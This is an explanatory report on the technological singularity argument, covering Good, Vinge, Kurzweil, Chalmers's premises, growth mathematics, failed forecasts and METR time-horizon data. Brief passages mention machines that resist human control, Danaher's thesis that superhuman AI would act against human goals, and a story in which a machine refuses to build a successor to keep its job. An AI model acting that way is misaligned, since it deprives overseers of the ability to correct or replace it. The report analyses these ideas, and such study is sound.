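# The technological singularity: the argument from continuing progress, to machines that match humans, to rapid transformation

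## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines reach human intelligence, then improve themselves or build better successors so fast that the world soon changes radically. For that to happen, AI has to keep improving and match humans in the abilities that matter, and rapid change has to follow. The argument dates from the 1960s. The name is a little older, and people have used it to mean several different things.

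### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He left out this condition when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

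The machine Good had in mind would probably contain a very large artificial neural net, a network of simple connected units modelled on brain cells. It would be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once, as in the brain. An instructor would train it by positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child. It would need to be highly skilled with ordinary language, partly so that the instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. These ideas still seem sound today, but Good also proposed to connect the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

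A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had sketched the route. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. By "explosive" development he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen, which does not require anything to become infinite. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

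Good also replied to an early objection in the 1965 paper. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to stop there, but he thought that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Much of the argument depends on this guess. Good gave a reason to expect that better machines would follow the first one, but he didn't estimate how much better each would be or how long each would take to build.

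### The history of the word

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam summarized the conversation in one sentence that has no quotation marks and does not mention intelligent machines. It is unclear from this summary which of the two men used the word "singularity", but later writers tend to present the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann.

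Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, made that connection. According to the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist that to set a story more than a century ahead, an author now needed a nuclear war in between so that the world would remain intelligible.

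The fuller statement came ten years later, at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
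- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Mainly for that reason, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

In Vinge's account, progress then speeds up because something smarter is driving it, and that progress includes creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution, where most animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to outpace humans in a similar way. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.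 He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway, but said Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge did not treat the event as certain. He described a future in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the complex design work required, and superhuman intelligence never emerges. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, later called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario, though "not at all a sure thing". He explained in the same talk that he chose the word for its meanings in mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing necessarily becomes infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He also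 distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people may dispute when it began, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a wide audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which was at the top of Amazon's science bestsellers when The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* covered it that October. Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He put it at around 2045. Machine intelligence is central to the book, but the definition does not mention it. His central idea is the law of accelerating returns, a general tendency of evolution and technology to speed up. He expected humans to merge with their machines, whereas Good and Vinge had written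 of machines leaving humans behind.

### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 the term "technological singularity" covered several different claims. In a post that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the future of AI, sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The first school, accelerating change, is Kurzweil's. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

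Vinge stands for the event horizon. Here the core claim is that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind. In its strong form the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since anyone who could say what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least that smart. Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, the chess computer: to know where it will move, you must play at its level. (The illustration supports less than the strong claim, because a spectator who cannot foresee one move may still foresee who wins.)

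Yudkowsky placed himself in Good's school, which predicts an intelligence explosion. If intelligence is the source of technology, and technology can improve intelligence, then the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence, machine intelligence far above that of the most intelligent human, before it reaches physical limits.

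Yudkowsky mainly argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 that extends today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI conflicts with two of the strong claims. The strong event horizon rules out such predictions, and under the strong intelligence explosion, progress would outpace those trends. Vinge does not quite fit one category, because his 1993 essay describes both an intelligence explosion and an event horizon. The categories are still useful because people often offer evidence for one idea as evidence for another. A smooth trend in chip prices, for instance, is weak evidence about whether an AI could design a better AI.

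The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, classified the meanings differently, distinguishing three senses of the word. The loose sense is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. The very strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between these is the core sense, an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. From here on, this report uses "singularity" in the core sense, together with the break in human history that proponents expect the explosion to cause. The core sense has the advantage of being a claim supported by an argument that people can examine and dispute, and Chalmers went on to set out that argument formally.

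### Linear, exponential and faster growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays fixed, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each time. Kurzweil's example is a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. Kurzweil speaks of a "knee" where such a curve turns upward, but where an exponential seems to turn depends on the scale of the graph.

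Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that itself shrinks. Chalmers gives an example that he calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computer processors, and the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The table compares this with the slower kinds of growth, starting each from 1.

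| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 1 every two years) | Exponential (doubles every two years) | Faster than exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

After two years all three quantities equal 2, so an observer with only those readings could not tell which kind of growth each one followed. The numbers in the last column equal 4 divided by the years left until year four. Their growth rate rises with the quantity, from 25 per cent a year at the start to 50 per cent when the quantity reaches 2 and 100 per cent when it reaches 4. This is hyperbolic growth. At year four the formula divides by zero, which mathematicians call a singularity.

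An exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil himself said that the growth rates in his forecast stay finite and only look vertical. Even the "double" exponential growth he finds in some trends, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, gives a finite number for every date.

Physical limits would stop any real machine before it reached the end of the last column. Chalmers accepted this, but replied that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so speed and intelligence could go far beyond ours before growth stops. He also distinguished speed from intelligence, because either could in principle increase without the other. Vinge had made a similar point, doubting that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

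### Recursive self-improvement

The mechanism behind the explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does some or all of the work of making better AI, which then does that work better. For example, a system helps to find a better training method, and its developers, or the system itself, use that method to build a new system. The new system is better at AI research, so it finds the next improvement sooner or finds a larger one, and the process repeats.

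The "self" in "self-improvement" is loose, since the new system may be a separate machine or an upgraded version of the old one. Good considered both cases. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and answered that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit, "by acquiring new equipment".

The improvement can also be in hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves its software, the technology of its chips, or the production of those chips. The loops run at different speeds because each round of the software loop requires training a new model, while each round of the production loop requires building new factories. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first and chip production last.

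A loop of this kind does not have to end in an explosion. Money in a savings account, for example, earns interest on its interest, but the balance grows exponentially at best. One way to state the condition for an explosion, based on Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, is that each improvement must lead on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement leads to about ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until something else stops it.

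The words "some or all" in the definition cover a wide range, so people who look at the same facts can disagree about whether the process has begun. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such a disagreement. AI researchers have started to use AI to speed up their own work, which some observers see as the early stages of Good's loop and others see as ordinary tool use, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

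The disagreement has practical stakes in 2026 because companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research, as Booth reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October, more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, urged governments to act before an intelligence explosion starts (Moskovsky Komsomolets, *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»*, 2026).

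## What are the three steps of the argument, and how do they fit together?

The argument for the singularity is a chain in which each link starts where the previous one ends. One can write it as numbered premises:

1. *Continuing development.* AI keeps improving and does not stop for good below the human level.
2. *Comparability.* If AI keeps improving, machines will match humans in general, or in the abilities that the argument needs, above all AI research.
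3. *Transformation.* This step has two parts.
   - 3a. If machines match humans in this way, machine ability will soon rise far above the human level.
   - 3b. If machine ability rises in this way, the world will soon change radically.

Together, the premises imply that the world will change radically soon after machines match humans. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise, but can accept everything before that premise.

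Steps one and two do not entail 3a, which adds a claim about how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible. Suppose that machines become as good at AI research as a capable human researcher, and that each costs about as much to run as a researcher's salary. Laboratories can then hire from a larger pool, but if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may continue at its old pace or even slow down. In that case, AI has kept improving and machines have matched humans, but no explosion has followed.

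They do not entail 3b either, even with 3a added. Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, a post on his philosophy blog, distinguished intelligence from power, by which he meant the capacity to act in the real world. Some people think enough intelligence brings power, while others think engineers can keep the two apart, for example by building an "oracle" that only answers questions. If the latter are right, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still change little.

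Radical change could also come without 3a. Machines that are no better than people, but cheap and very numerous, might transform the economy. Danaher similarly argued that if machines exceeded humans without setting off an intelligence explosion, many of the good and bad consequences would be the same, though perhaps less severe.

### Equivalence, extension and amplification

Much of the later philosophical discussion starts from the version that Chalmers published in 2010. He first defined three levels. "AI" is machine intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises connect the levels:

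- Equivalence: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
- Extension: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Amplification: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concluded that, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist "before too long". "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of the three waits. He thought "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he chose the looser limit because he wanted a conclusion that was conservative and still interesting.

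A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban on the research. Chalmers did not define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial. His definition leaves it unclear whether resource limits count. In 2010 he allowed that they might or might not, and in a 2012 reply to his commentators he listed them among the defeaters. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, then a world where the explosion stops for lack of chips is no counterexample to his conclusion, even though no singularity happens there. The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore reduces what the premises have to establish. To predict what will actually happen, a reader also has to estimate how likely the defeaters are.

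The table shows how his premises correspond to the three steps.

| Step | Counterpart in Chalmers's argument | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuing development | No separate premise; continued progress is part of the support for equivalence | A halt because of war, a ban or lack of interest counts as a defeater |
| 2. Comparability | Equivalence, and part of extension | The standard is an average human, who cannot do AI research |
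| 3a. Rapid rise in machine ability | The rest of extension, and amplification | "Soon" means within decades |
| 3b. Radical change in the world | None | The argument ends when AI++ exists |

Chalmers's extension premise covers parts of two steps because he set the human level at the average person, and a machine at that level could not replace AI researchers. In his argument for the premise, people improve whatever method produced the first AI, and machines take over the design work only from AI+ onwards. If step two requires machines to match AI researchers, it ends partway through the extension premise. Ordinary engineering might therefore bring machines from the level of an average person to that of a skilled researcher without any feedback loop.

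For 3b, Chalmers offered no premise, only the remark that systems with superintelligent outputs would have a transformative impact whether or not they were conscious. He said a fuller argument would need to connect the capacities people care about, such as doing science, making weapons or being happy, to a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. Most of the capacities people care about do not amplify themselves, so they will grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with one that does. He found this connection more plausible for science than for happiness.

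### Other ways of dividing the argument

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume of essays for and against, Eden, Moor and colleagues wondered whether the notion of a singularity was coherent, because accounts of it disagreed about its causes, its timescale, and even whether it was an event or a period. They found two ideas common to all the accounts, acceleration and discontinuity, and treated the pair as necessary and sufficient for a singularity hypothesis. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence as a defining feature, explaining that the earlier definition had taken it as implied. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adopted the 2012 definition with three components: a quantity, its accelerating growth, and a discontinuity in human history to which the growth leads.

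Naming the quantity is useful because contributors to the 2012 volume had different ones in mind, including computations per second per dollar, economic output and machine intelligence. But the scheme leaves out comparability, since economic output could accelerate until it transformed society without any machine ever matching a person. The discontinuity corresponds roughly to 3b, and a critic can reject it while accepting the rest. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but argues that on a cosmic scale this transition matters no more than earlier ones. Eden calls this a powerful counterargument, but it does little to weaken 3b, which concerns human affairs and could be true even if the change had no significance for the rest of the universe.

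In their chapter of the volume, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon put the main division later in the argument. According to Eden and colleagues, the chapter argues that an explosion is likely, examines some of the consequences and recommends ways to make the outcome beneficial. The evidence half covers the steps up to and including 3a. The import half covers 3b and whether the change would be good or bad, a question the three steps leave open.

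Danaher arranged the same views on a scale. The lowest is that there will be no human-level AI, followed by the views that there will be AI, then AI+, then an explosion. People differ in how far up the scale they go. He also added two theses about what follows. The unfriendliness thesis is that machines above the human level will very probably have goals opposed to ours, or act against our goals. The inevitability thesis is that people cannot avoid creating such machines. Someone can accept the whole argument for a singularity and reject both theses.

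Forethought's three feedback loops give 3a more than one way to be true. If the software loop alone does not produce an explosion, the two hardware loops still might. An objection that applies only to the software loop therefore does not rule out a slower explosion, but it may still refute the claim that one would happen soon.

### Where to put the word "soon"

The argument is interesting only if it includes some claim about speed. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Chalmers that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because human intelligence would eventually reach any level without AI. He cited the rise in IQ scores, about three points a decade, and the development of culture. Chalmers replied that this left out time, since three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

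Versions of the argument differ in which premise contains the claim of rapid change, and that premise needs more evidence than the others. In what Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration, the claim is in the first step. Proponents argue that technological progress has long been accelerating and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. If it does, they conclude, it will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies. No premise mentions a machine that matches a person. The forecast that acceleration will continue therefore needs the most evidence, and most critics of these premises dispute it. Theodore Modis, for example, holds that technological progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration.

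Vinge placed the rapid change immediately after step two. Once machines equal humans, he wrote, people can surely build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, summarised by Elon University, he called this "only a small leap". His version needs only a weak form of 3a, a single improvement beyond the human level, but a strong form of 3b, in which machines only somewhat smarter than the smartest human are enough to end the human era.

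In the email exchange published as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hanson wrote that he and the philosopher Max More both disputed Vinge's timing. Vinge replied that the speed of machines could plausibly make the change look vertical compared with the human phase.

Chalmers used "soon after" in both the extension and amplification premises, but his formal argument for amplification shows only that AI++ would arrive at some point. To conclude that it would arrive soon after AI+, he separately assumed that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. A reader could therefore agree that each generation of machines would design a better one and still doubt that the process would be quick.

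Danaher's explosion thesis holds that each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. It sets no time limit or minimum gain, so it would hold even if generations were a century apart or every gain were tiny. This makes the thesis easier to believe, but it gives less support to 3b.

Thorstad attacks a much faster version. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and he regards such exponential growth as often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But Chalmers defined "soon after" as within decades, and suggested 100 times human intelligence as one possible threshold for AI++. Starting from the human level, doubling every two years would reach that threshold in a little over 13 years. The same growth could therefore fit Chalmers's conclusion and still be too slow for Thorstad to count as an explosion,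 so they disagree partly about how fast an explosion has to be, as well as about what will happen.

### Starting below the human level

Chalmers noted that the path to AI++ could in principle start with a self-improving system far below humans in overall intelligence, as long as each generation was significantly more intelligent than the last and could continue the process. The series would pass the human level along the way, so matching humans would be a result of the explosion instead of its trigger.

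Chalmers's theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Nobody had implemented one in 2010, and Chalmers saw large practical obstacles. Schmidhuber was more optimistic and argued in his commentary that the design was well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Evolution might be an indirect example, since less intelligent animals have had more intelligent descendants, but Chalmers meant a more direct kind of creation. Humans were still the clearest case he could find of a system able to amplify intelligence, and he did not think it obvious that anything less intelligent could do so.

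A program that is excellent at AI research but hopeless at everything else would bypass step two only if that step requires machines to match humans in general, since the program would satisfy a version that requires only a match in AI research. To bypass both versions, a machine would have to improve itself despite being worse than people even at AI research, perhaps by working faster or in many copies.

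An explosion that begins below the human level has further to go, and human researchers don't prove that a designer below that level is good enough to start one. A sceptic who would have objected to step two can therefore make much the same objection to 3a.

Chalmers also discussed another route, enhancing human brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. He counted sufficiently intelligent people with non-biological parts as AI+. These enhanced people might then find further enhancements. He suspected that this would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's structure may impose its own limits.

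### What it means for a step to bear the most weight

A step could be called the most important if the conclusion fails without it. Every step in the numbered chain meets this test, so it doesn't help rank them. The test is more useful when there are other routes to the same conclusion. Step two, in the version that requires a general match with humans, is easier to do without than step 3a, because the bypass avoids step two but still relies on the feedback loop.

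One can also mean that a step is the least certain. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives step one a probability of 0.95, step two 0.9 if step one is true, and step three 0.3 if both are true. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.26. To divide the doubt among the steps, one can take the negative logarithm of each probability, which is zero for a step that is certain and grows as the probability falls. The three values add up to the value for the whole argument, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

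| Step | Probability, given earlier steps | Negative natural logarithm | Share of total | Probability of the conclusion if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 8% | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 88% | 0.855 |
| Whole argument | 0.26 | 1.36 | 100% | – |

Step three accounts for about 88 per cent of the doubt. The last column shows that even a perfect argument for step one would barely change the probability of the conclusion, but one for step three would more than triple it.

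The shares depend on how finely one divides the argument. If step three's 0.3 comes from 0.5 for 3a and 0.6 for 3b, their shares are about 51 and 38 per cent. If someone instead divides step three into four equally doubtful premises, each has a probability of about 0.74 and a share of 22 per cent, even though their beliefs have not changed. An author can therefore make a step look safer by dividing it into smaller premises or by leaving out part of it, as arguments that end with superintelligence leave out 3b.

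The subject would be worth studying even if the overall probability were low. Danaher thought a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion would be enough to deserve attention. Chalmers thought even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

Finally, a step can be the least supported, which is different from being the least probable. A fair coin has only a 0.5 probability of landing heads, but the evidence for that number is excellent. Someone might give 3b a probability of 0.9 because it seems obvious, without having seen much of an argument for it. Danaher gave AI+ a probability of about 0.75, but he could not offer a number for the explosion because he could not estimate how likely it was that self-amplifying capacities exist or that limits on intelligence and resources would get in the way. New evidence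 is most likely to change people's minds about a poorly supported step.

### Where authors place the crux

In 1993 Vinge saw the controversy in step two, over whether a machine could be the equivalent of a human. He thought that if one could, there was little doubt that step three would follow.

Many critics have also focused on comparability, the step in which machines match humans. Thorstad sorts most earlier objections into two groups. Chris Nunn, Francis Heylighen and Jesse Prinz questioned whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, or whether it applies here. Hubert Dreyfus, J. R. Lucas, Arkady Plotnitsky, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith denied that machines would reach the human level any time soon. Neither group's objections give much reason to doubt 3a if machines do match humans.

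The commentaries on Chalmers's paper followed a similar pattern. Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the 26 contributions and found that only three of them engaged with his arguments in detail. Plotnitsky objected to the equivalence premise, arguing that the brain and the evolution that produced it might be too complex to reproduce. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create the more powerful kind of system that he thought AI++ would require. Only Drew McDermott concentrated on amplification, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit.

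Chalmers considered the "most crucial assumption" to be the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis belongs to 3a. In his reply to commentators, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it, since the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

He also passed on a parody that shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. A teacher in one of his audiences suggested defining a "superteacher" as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. One likely reason is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably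 produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The form of the argument cannot show that designing AI is different, so any case that it is must rest on facts about AI.

Thorstad also places the crux in 3a, but more broadly. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the growth assumptions, which are that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate and will keep doing so until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The proportionality thesis does not guarantee this. It specifies no timescale, so it could be true even if each generation of machines took decades to build the next.

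The two philosophers also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, but says he would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation allows. Thorstad considers sustained growth of this kind so implausible at the outset that its advocates must give "many excellent reasons" for it. Until they do, he thinks it appropriate to assign the hypothesis a low probability.

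## Will progress continue until machines match humans?

The first step of the argument is the claim that AI will keep improving and will not stall permanently below the human level. Some people support this claim by extrapolating from decades of progress in computing and AI, which they expect will probably continue. Others use an argument that doesn't depend on those trends, which is that the human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence, and evolution produced it without a plan.

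### Accelerating returns and dated predictions

The most ambitious extrapolation is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution and technology tend to speed up. Kurzweil knew that any single technology matures and slows down, but expected another to take over. In computers, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, while the price of computation kept falling.

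The "law" is a generalization from past cases, and nothing guarantees that a replacement will be ready when the old technology reaches its limits. It is also mostly about hardware. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore did not consider hardware trends a good guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

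Many people have nonetheless given dates. Chalmers collected several of them, and the table adds his own.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Wrong; he had already disowned it |
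| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but surprising before about 2040 | Open |

The failed predictions are evidence about how fast AI progresses, but Good's being wrong about the year 2000 does not show that nobody will ever build such a machine. Still, Chalmers saw a pattern in the history of AI where the pioneers of a method made optimistic predictions and disappointment followed. Many of those predictions had not been obviously unreasonable, so he thought their failure should make people significantly less confident in new ones.

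### The population curve that ended in November 2026

A famous extrapolation from outside computing concerns world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has since passed.

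In ordinary exponential growth, each person adds the same number of people per year on average, however many people there are. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed instead that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming hazards and grows at a faster rate. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to the population N, which gives

dN/dt = aN²

This is the same as saying that 1/N falls by a fixed amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount reaches zero at a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. The best fit to the data was very close to this simple version:

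N = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The growth is hyperbolic, like the speed explosion in Chalmers's example, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7 per cent, and the statistical error on the final date was five and a half years. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. He and his co-authors wanted to intensify the debate on population control.

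For decades the forecast did well. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. It fell behind around 2000. The formula predicted about 27 billion people for 2020, but there were fewer than 8 billion. On the predicted doomsday, there were about 8.3 billion.

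The curve failed because people began to have fewer children. The formula required the population growth rate to keep rising, to 3.7 per cent a year by 2000, but it peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3 per cent by 2000. Famine did not cause the fall, although the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to the lack of any limit on resources in the model. Birth rates dropped most in countries that were becoming richer, more urban and better educated. The formula had assumed that people would have more children as they became able to support more.

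This failure is relevant to AI in two ways. First, the growth rate began to fall around 1970, but the population stayed ahead of the curve for about another 25 years because it had built up a lead. A quantity can stay on trend long after the process behind the trend has changed, so it is better to watch the growth rate than the level. Second, the stated error of five and a half years was far too small because it left out the chance that the formula was wrong. According to the blog post, a similar curve with a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

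The population case is less of a problem for step one itself. World population kept growing after it left the curve, and it has nearly tripled since 1960. Someone who had predicted only that it would one day pass 8 billion would have been right. Step one is the same kind of prediction, since it requires only that AI pass a finite level, whatever curve it follows.

### Progress that levels off

Critics of accelerating change, including Modis, often object that real-world growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls in line with how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the rate is still 99 per cent of its initial value, and at 10 per cent it is 90 per cent. The early part of the curve is therefore almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

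This makes it risky to extend an exponential indefinitely, but also hard to say where the ceiling is. AI could follow an S-curve and still level off far above the human level. Chalmers doubted that human brains are close to the limits of intelligence. Rejecting step one because of the S-curve requires an even stranger coincidence, that the ceiling for AI is below a level that billions of brains already reach.

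The objection is stronger when it concerns a particular method. For example, a system that learns mainly by imitating human writing might stop improving somewhat below the level of the best human writers, even if other systems could go further. Progress would then depend on a new method, as it did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil's history gives some reason to expect a new method, but it doesn't show how long one would take to arrive.

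### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of recent progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks and measures each task's difficulty by the time people need. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in only a few minutes.

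Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was a little over six months, so growth has sped up, and it shows no sign yet of flattening out as an S-curve would.

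METR's time horizons are based mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are those of someone with little prior context, such as a new hire, and an experienced member of a project might be much faster. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

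Long tasks are also scarce and expensive to test on people. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were at least eight hours long. It had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. This widens the error ranges. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

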